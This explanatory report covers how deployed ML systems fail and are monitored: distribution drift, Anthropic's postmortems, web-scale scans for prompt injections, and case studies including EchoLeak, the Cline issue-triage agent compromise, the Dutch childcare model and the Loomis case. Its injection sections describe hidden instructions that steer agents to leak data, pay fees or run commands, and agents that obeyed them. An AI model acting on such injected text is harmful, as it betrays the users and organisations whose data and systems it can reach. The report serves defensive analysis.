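By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 warrants a closer look, and anything higher is a large shift. The result of 0.130 would therefore be a reason to find out why more people with low incomes are applying.

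These limits are only a convention, and they don't depend on the size of the groups. If the past group is very large and the population hasn't changed, chance alone gives an average PSI of about (number of bands − 1) / (number of new applicants). With ten bands and 100 new applicants, this average is 0.09, almost enough for a warning. With 10,000 applicants, it is 0.0009.

A high population stability index (PSI) doesn't mean that the model has got worse. An advertising campaign aimed at students could push it to 0.3 while the model still scores students accurately. A low PSI when the model is failing is more dangerous. In a recession, applicants may report the same incomes and debts as last year, but more of them will lose their jobs and default. The PSI would stay near zero while the model's predictions failed.

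### When the true answers come late or never

To tell these cases apart, the bank has to know which borrowers repaid. Borrowers who default often pay for months first, so the bank may need a year to find out how good its April model was, and by then the model will have decided on a year's worth of loans. A two-week canary release lets the bank compare approvals, but it is too short to compare defaults.

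A bank that uses a model to screen loan applicants never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could learn this for some of them by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects, but it would make more bad loans as a result.

In a hospital, the response to a prediction can change the outcome. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics in time and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm looks false in the records. A chatbot's operator may have no agreed right answer to compare its output with. The operator then has to rely on substitutes, such as how often users press a "thumbs down" button, but users may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

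### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025 all these methods were slow to catch a real loss of quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes it in unusual detail. A postmortem is a report that engineers write after a fault. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three families of chips and offers them through its own service, Amazon's and Google's. Users began complaining of worse answers in early August. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August.

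The oldest bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started mistakenly sending some short requests to servers being prepared for inputs of up to a million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the software spread work across servers caused it to misdirect many more short requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

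About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misdirected. A low rate per request can affect this many users. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of at least one being misdirected. The actual requests weren't independent, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the earlier ones. Some users therefore got a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. The share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

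On 25 August, a faulty setting on one family of chips, Google's TPUs, caused the next bug. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might include a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

The history of the last bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely next token at temperature zero, where the model should always choose it. The model calculated probabilities in the 16-bit format bf16, but the compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, carried out some steps in 32 bits to save time. As a result, steps that should have ranked the same token highest sometimes ranked different ones highest.

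A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a token can be lost this way. The most likely token has a probability of 0.7013, which bf16 rounds to 0.7031, the nearest value it can represent. One step sets the cut-off at the highest rounded probability, 0.7031. Another step compares the unrounded 0.7013 with that cut-off and discards the token, even though it is the most likely one.

Anthropic added a workaround in 2024. On 26 August 2025 it released code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a separate fault in the compiler. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and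 even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and reversed the change there on 4 September. User reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, so Anthropic reversed the change in that model on 12 September. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed.

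### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these measures failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged model could still reach the right final answer on a test. The tests were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which made faults harder to reproduce. Because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, engineers couldn't trace the complaints to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's change to how requests were distributed among servers.

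The first bug was especially hard to detect because it affected so few requests. Even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer, a benchmark score would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, which is less than half the standard error for a model that scores 80% on a 500-question test.

Complaints were hardly more informative. If users normally mark 2% of answers as bad, but mark 10% of those the bug has spoiled, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.064%. With the normal rate known, a rise that small reaches two standard errors after about 190,000 answers. A service with millions of users produces that many answers quickly, but its complaint rate probably varies by more than 0.06 percentage points from day to day for unrelated reasons.

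Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working software from broken software and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. It added a check for unexpected characters before release and planned tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. Some users suspected it of reducing quality because of high demand, but it denied ever doing so. Outsiders can't check that denial directly, though the dates and technical details make the account of the three bugs credible.

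Public information about the routing bug changed over time. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status notices, said the bug affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and listed it as resolved. The 16% figure appeared eight days later, along with the news that the fix had not reached all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or Amazon's until 18 September.

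### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

The next spring, users again complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the company's products. The models had not changed.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which sets how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and Anthropic considered this an acceptable tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April.

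On 26 March it released a change to reduce computation when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every later step. The model kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce.

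On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between actions and, usually, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, scores dropped by 3% on one test in a wider set, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it.

| Change or fault | Days until repair began | Why earlier checks didn't stop it |
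|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | 30 | No continuous quality tests on the live system |
| Nonsense tokens, 2025 | 8 | No check for unexpected characters |
| Likeliest token dropped, 2025 | 9 (Haiku 3.5), 17 (Opus 3) | Appeared only under some conditions |
| Lower reasoning effort, 2026 | 34 | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Reasoning deleted repeatedly, 2026 | 15 | Appeared only in sessions that had been idle |
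| Limit on words, 2026 | 4 | Tests too narrow |

In both years, complaints prompted the search, and Anthropic had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation. The continuous tests it promised in 2025 did not prevent the second episode, perhaps because they were meant for the systems that run the model, while the new faults were in the program around it. Engineers removed the word limit faster than the other faults, after deleting lines from the instructions one at a time and measuring the effect. Anthropic now plans to run broad tests for every change to these instructions, release risky changes gradually and have more employees use the same version of Claude Code as its customers.

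Users also collected evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match the causes it lists. The audit was possible because users had access to the session files, whereas applicants refused by a bank's loan model could not expect similar access.

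Anthropic lost some users' trust through its handling of the complaints. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and felt that the company had denied an obvious problem. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the tool directly, whereas in an automated process it can go unnoticed until several tasks later. Complaints are therefore a poor way to detect failures in systems that nobody is watching.

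### Hidden instructions on public web pages

The operator caused the faults described in both postmortems. Attacks come from outside, and some of the evidence is public, because an attacker can put an indirect prompt injection on a web page for AI agents to read.

In April 2026 Google published a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Google first used software to find typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the surrounding page, and people checked the results. Most initial matches were harmless, because articles explaining prompt injection quote the same phrases.

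Among the real injections, Google found pranks, requests to add useful context to summaries, and attempts to make assistants recommend a business. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never stopped loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others instructed the agent to delete the user's files. Google considered these attacks crude and saw little use of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

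The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so it is unclear whether the increase could be chance. It easily could be if cases rose from 50 to 66, but not if they rose from 5,000 to 6,600. The scan left out most social media, where people have also found injections.

The security company Forcepoint ran a parallel search. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes examples from live sites, including full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Others look less like crime. One site has a hidden footer with instructions for assistants to credit the site's author and keep mentioning cows. Another page contains a request for a secret key but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a security puzzle, so it may well be an exercise. Sewani writes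 that every case ends in a real-world action, but documents no agent that obeyed.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani, however, took the similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools.

A larger count suggests that the wording may be similar simply because people copy it. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 suspicious phrases and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Copying seems to be normal even among site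 owners who only want to annoy or repel AI programs.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Forbid reuse of personal details or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. About 70% of all injections were in parts of a page that a browser never displays.

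A search for known phrases will miss attackers who avoid them. It would not find the forged data that fooled agents in experiments by Choi's team, because that data contained no instruction. The counts are therefore better evidence about common, clumsy injections than about careful attacks.

Injections may also be much more common in documents that people expect a machine to judge. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a study of 196,682 CVs, about 1% of which contained hidden instructions, more than a thousand times the rate on web pages. The article also reports that Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to influence what assistants remembered about them.

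### What changed from July 2026

In July, the security firm Zscaler reported two campaigns aimed at AI agents, which qualified the April finding of no coordinated campaigns. In one, a website offered a fake add-on for the programming language Python and used hidden keywords to rank high in search results. The site also contained instructions, placed outside the visible page, for agents to pay a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the researchers linked the operator to ten software repositories connected with similar sites. This suggests a coordinated campaign, although its methods were still simple.

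By September, a government-aligned group had apparently used the technique too. *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a prompt injection in malware that was meant to interfere with AI tools that analyse code.

Interest among criminals grew too. The security firm Bitsight studied 16 underground forums and found that mentions of a group of topics that included AI agents and indirect prompt injection rose by 67% from February to August, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). The figure counts mentions rather than attacks, and much of the rise may concern agents as tools for hacking rather than as targets.

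### Attempts and successes

An injection on a web page harms someone only if an agent reads it, the model follows it, and the agent is able to carry it out. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a page with an injected instruction to send money, 5% of them can make payments, and the model follows the instruction 1% of the time. The attacker can expect five payments. The web scans count pages, but they don't measure how many agents visit them, what share of those agents can make payments, or how often the model follows the instruction.

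Laboratory tests can estimate how often models follow injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models and common forms of web page. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the injections in up to 8% of trials, and smaller models did so most often. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model identify where a passage came from. Zscaler tried its payment scam on 26 models in an isolated test system, and four paid, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Nobody knows how many agents with access to money run on those four models, so this result can't be used to calculate a rate for real users.

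Cryptocurrency payments are public, which allowed a rare check on whether the scam had worked. The scammer's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that any agent outside the test paid the fee.

A harmless field test provides better evidence that deployed agents act on what they read. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined documentation that companies publish for AI agents and found 120 sites pointing to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and supplied packages that only sent a signal when installed. Within an hour, signals arrived from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The pages contained outdated or mistaken references rather than hidden orders, but a criminal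 could have registered the same names first.

Security firms that monitor the web rarely see what happens after an AI agent reads a page. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, therefore grades prompt injections by what the attacker wanted. It describes a scam page whose hidden text told an AI reviewer to approve its advertisement, and acknowledges that no success against a real reviewing system has been confirmed.

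The companies that run the agents are better placed to count how often their agents met an injection, how often they obeyed it, and how often a safeguard then stopped the action. Google's scan reports none of these figures for Google's own products. Details of successful attacks would help the next attacker, but a yearly total would reveal very little. Anthropic was similarly selective about its own faults, publishing the share of requests affected by the routing bug but not by the other two bugs of 2025 or any of the three changes of 2026.

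## Case reports of attacks and unexplained decisions

Scans of the web have found thousands of attempted attacks on AI agents, but hardly any accounts of what happened to victims. Court records, official inquiries and security advisories fill part of that gap. A well-investigated case proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory and shows which steps led to it, but not how common it is, because that would also require counting the times the system worked and the failures nobody investigated.

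### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, chats and documents. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security reported a flaw in it to Microsoft (Willison, 2025). The flaw became known as EchoLeak and is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot retrieved that email as background for an answer, it followed the instructions to collect private information and write it into a web address. The request to that address sent the information to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the attack as "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on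 anything.

Willison had seen simpler versions in a dozen other products. He blames a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which a system can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send data out.

Aim Security demonstrated the flaw with a controlled attack. According to the security firm Field Effect, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both scores measure what an attacker could have done and don't show whether there were any victims.

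The flaw probably harmed no customers. Microsoft told Fortune that none had been affected. An Aim Security executive told Windows Central that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations open to the attack, but that the evidence suggested no customer had suffered. Three days after the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed its exploitation as "none", according to the catalogue entry reproduced by GCVE (2025).

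The main evidence here is Microsoft's own statement. Microsoft ran the service and was best placed to look for traces of an attack, but it also had an interest in finding none. Customers can't always check for themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent, in which the stolen data left from the supplier's servers, so the victim's own security records might not show the theft.

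### The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports

In 2026 a prompt-injection flaw led to an attack on users of Cline, a free AI tool for programmers. Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, a site where anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug. On 21 December 2025 they set up an agent, built on Claude, to read and sort new issues. The agent processed issues from any GitHub user and could run commands on the machine it worked on (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*).

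An attacker could therefore put instructions in an issue's title and get the agent to run a program. The agent's machine had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a store of temporary files with the software that built a new release each night. By replacing those files, the attacker could run their own program during the nightly build, which had access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

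The security researcher Adnan Khan found this route and reported it privately on 1 January. The developers did nothing until he published it on 9 February, then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing the credentials. But they deleted the wrong credential for npm, a registry from which programmers install software. The exposed one still worked, although the page they used to check showed no active credentials.

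At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used it to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. Anyone who installed this version also got OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent they had not asked for. The developers published a clean version about eight hours later.

They compared the unauthorised release with the previous one file by file and found one difference, an added instruction to install OpenClaw. They also traced every release since 21 December in all four places where they distribute Cline and found no other unauthorised version. Rizwan calls the impact low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the attacker could have released something much more harmful.

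It is less certain how the intruder got the credential. Rizwan describes the route an attacker could have taken and credits Khan with spotting signs of intrusion in the nightly builds, but he doesn't identify the issue that tricked the agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to an unknown actor who exploited the same flaw. That is the most likely explanation, though the public evidence for the injection is indirect. Neither Rizwan nor GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an advisory on the release, gives the number of people who installed it.

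The attack also depended on ordinary human mistakes. The developers left a warning unanswered for 39 days and then deleted the wrong credential. Without either mistake, the unauthorised release would probably not have happened. They have since removed the agent and decided that any future agent will have read-only access and will not be able to run commands.

### A wig and a supply of fake licences

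During the COVID-19 pandemic, California relied on a private company, ID.me, to verify the identity of people who claimed unemployment benefits. Eric Jaklitsch, a man from New Jersey, attacked this system using his own face. He collected stolen names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web and claimed benefits under those names.

Prosecutors said a New Jersey man got past ID.me with fake driving licences from several states and a large, curly orange wig, according to The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K*. Frank on Fraud, a fraud specialist's blog, reports that he wore wigs and disguises in all his pictures, whatever the age or sex of the person he claimed to be.

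Such systems usually compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. If ID.me's software did so here, it may have matched the faces correctly each time, since both pictures showed Jaklitsch. The deployed system still failed, because it accepted forged licences and let one man pass as many people. A more accurate face-matching model would not have helped with the forgeries, but a search for the same face under different names might have.

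ID.me's investigators eventually noticed him and alerted the authorities. He was fairly easy to detect because he reused selfies and phone numbers and had benefit cards sent to the same address.

The known size of the fraud grew as the case went on. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig*, based on the original charges, put it at 78 or more false claims, of which about 68 succeeded, and roughly $900,000. By the time of his sentencing in May 2023, the figures in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* were at least 180 claims and losses of at least $3.4 million. (The sentence also covered a separate fraud involving small-business loans.)

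Sixty-eight of the 78 attempts succeeded (87%), but this rate does not estimate how often the identity check failed, because it covers only the claims that investigators had linked to one careless man. It excludes the millions of honest claimants whom the system verified correctly, and it may also miss fraudsters who escaped notice by using a new face, phone number and address for each claim.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

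Dutch officials wrongly treated parents as fraudsters. The tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model, described in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), to choose which applications to check. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect and gave each new application a risk score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no information about why a score was high.

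The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It found this use unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

The wider scandal came to light because parents, a lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament persisted. Tens of thousands of parents had to repay benefits, and the sums often ruined them. A parliamentary committee titled its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned in January 2021.

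The model was only one of several causes. The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs themselves had to return the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019. Officials also selected some families without using the model. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families who had lost their benefit because the tax authority suspected the childminding agency they used.

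A rough formula helps to separate these effects. The average loss to honest families from this kind of check is

(chance of a check) × (chance that the check finds a fault) × (amount reclaimed)

The model affects the chance that a family is checked, officials affect the chance that a check finds fault, and the repayment rule affects the amount reclaimed. Suppose that 2% of honest Dutch families are checked, officials find some fault in 10% of these, and a mild rule reclaims €500. The average loss is €1 per family. If the model doubles the chance of a check for foreign nationals, their average loss is €2. If a harsh rule then reclaims €10,000 instead of €500, the averages rise to €20 for Dutch families and €40 for foreign nationals.

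In this invented example, the model makes the burden unequal, and the rule makes it twenty times heavier for everyone. Switching off the model would have ended the inequality it caused, but families would still have lost €10,000 over a missing receipt. With a fair rule, a mistaken high score would mostly have meant some lost time and paperwork for a family.

It is unclear how many of the affected parents came under suspicion because of the model, or how much nationality contributed to any one family's score. The lack of stated reasons probably made the harm worse, because an official who doesn't know why the model flagged a file can't easily see that the reason was bad.

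### What the judge knew in State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him a high risk on all three of its scales.

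The trial judge mentioned these scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score whose calculation was a trade secret.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis*. It reasoned that he could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it also ruled that judges may not use COMPAS risk scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It required future reports containing the scores to include warnings about the secrecy of the method, the lack of a completed validation study for Wisconsin, and studies questioning whether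 the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

Checking the inputs can catch errors that could distort a score, such as a wrong date of birth or another person's conviction, but it doesn't reveal how much each answer counted. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The lawyers on both sides had few answers when the judges asked how it worked, and the court had refused to let the company that made it submit a brief.

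The effect of the score on the sentence is also hard to establish. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may be right, but people are not always aware of what influenced them, and nobody can repeat the hearing without the scores. An experiment that gave many judges the same file with and without a score could measure the average effect, but not the effect on Loomis's sentence. The case record shows that a court openly relied on a number that no one in the room could explain, but it doesn't establish that the number was wrong or that it lengthened his time in prison.

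### The refusal of a €10 phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice dealt differently with a similar claim of secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

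CK asked how the firm had reached this result. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the firm owed her a better explanation, or at least a proper reason for withholding one. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had already done enough.

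An expert appointed by a second court thought CK needed the formula, her own value for every factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so that she could check the explanation against other cases. The firm argued that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already given her. The second court then asked the CJEU what the law required.

The judges ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, so that they can contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. A company also can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse.

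The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, a bank could tell a refused loan applicant that it would have approved her if she had owed €2,000 less. The bank can work this out by rerunning its model with different inputs, but the answer holds only for the version of the model that made the decision. If the bank retrains the model before she has paid off the €2,000, it may refuse her again.

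The words "actually applied" matter for post hoc explanations generally, because a plausible list of reasons that doesn't match what the model did doesn't seem to satisfy the ruling, although the judges didn't discuss particular methods. They said that if the firm's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had shown her, it must explain the difference.

The court ruled that a company can't refuse access just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The judges also ruled out a provision in Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because EU law requires a decision in each case.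 Loomis had no comparable right to have someone independent examine the method.

The ruling doesn't settle whether the refusal was justified or explain why the firm thought CK couldn't pay €10 a month. The Vienna court still had to apply the ruling to her case, more than five years after the first Austrian decision in her favour.

### A second right to an explanation

The GDPR provision behind CK's case is aimed at fully automated decisions. The court had already extended it somewhat in its SCHUFA ruling. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. But if an official or loan officer actually weighs the case and makes the decision, the person affected may have no claim under this provision.

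Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of those cases. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system. Because the two rights overlap, Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
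| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the data processing, in CK's case the scoring firm | The organisation that used the system to make the decision |
| Which decisions | Fully automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system, if the person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
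| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 August 2026 |

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or entitlement to public benefits. Article 86 leaves out one category on that list, critical infrastructure, and EU and national law can make further exceptions.

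An amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed much of the Act in July 2026, complicates the date in the table. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act as a whole became applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, sets no later date for Article 86. But it postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk. Until then, a company could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and that Article 86 therefore has nothing to apply to, a question courts haven't settled.

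Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already in use when the postponed rules take effect is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that installs a credit model in 2026 could therefore argue that it owes refused applicants no explanation under Article 86 as long as it keeps the design. It is unclear whether routine retraining, which can reverse individual decisions without changing the design, would count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities, such as a tax office's risk model, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

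## Practitioner surveys and incident databases

Surveys and incident databases cover many failures in much less detail than a case report, which covers one failure that somebody has already investigated. Surveys can include events that never became public, because people may disclose things in an anonymous questionnaire that they wouldn't tell a journalist. But respondents decide for themselves what counts as an attack, and incident databases rely heavily on news reports.

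### What organisations feared in 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft asked 28 organisations how they protected their machine-learning systems from attack. At each one they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were in cybersecurity. The team left out start-ups and reported no response rate. They asked only about malicious attacks, not about distribution shift or other failures without an attacker.

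Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only five of all 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst, who was more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, said such attacks looked "futuristic".

The team also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Only two chose adversarial inputs, the subject of much of the research. The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. The answers reflect what organisations feared and do not measure how often attacks happened.

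### Five attacks among 139 practitioners

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked about events. Their anonymous questionnaire reached 139 practitioners, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists, and asked whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes. The researchers then asked for a short description:

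| What the 24 people described | Number |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Only 3.6% of the respondents described an attack on machine learning, five cases in all. Two of these were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents who reported them doubted that they were deliberate. Another respondent described data labellers who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

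The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, social media and direct messages in online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, so the response rate can't be calculated. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little about the topic, had never encountered it or found it irrelevant. If many others stayed away for the same reasons, the survey overstates how common attacks are. One person refused because of confidentiality, and if others did the same, the survey could instead understate how common attacks are. Even in a random sample of this size, five cases would be compatible with a true share between 1.5% and 8%.

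Respondents who had seen circumventions also reported more protective measures at their organisations. Attacks may prompt organisations to add such measures, but organisations that watch for attacks will also notice more of them.

As a check, the questionnaire included an invented attack that would supposedly delete a model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern, so ratings of concern evidently include some guesswork.

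### Broader questions and higher rates

Newer industry surveys report far higher rates. Business Today (2026) covers a survey by Sprinto, a compliance-software company, and BetaNews' *One in four organizations victims of AI data poisoning* covers a survey of British and US organisations. The consultancy Kroll and the security training institute SANS have also published surveys.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
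|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | An attack on machine learning that they could describe | 3.6% |
| Grosse and colleagues | Any "circumvention" of an AI system | 17.3% |
| BetaNews | Data poisoning | About 25% |
| Business Today | A major AI-related security incident in the past year | Nearly 33% |
| Kroll | A security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years | 76% |
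| SANS | Confirmed or suspected attacks that used AI | 78% |

The last row concerns a different problem. If a criminal writes a fraudulent email with a chatbot, the attack used AI, but no model at the victim's company has failed. In another survey, reported by IT Brief UK, 72% of organisations that were "very confident" they could prevent unauthorised AI data access had experienced it in the past year. Such access could plausibly include an employee pasting a customer file into an unapproved chatbot, which involves no attack.

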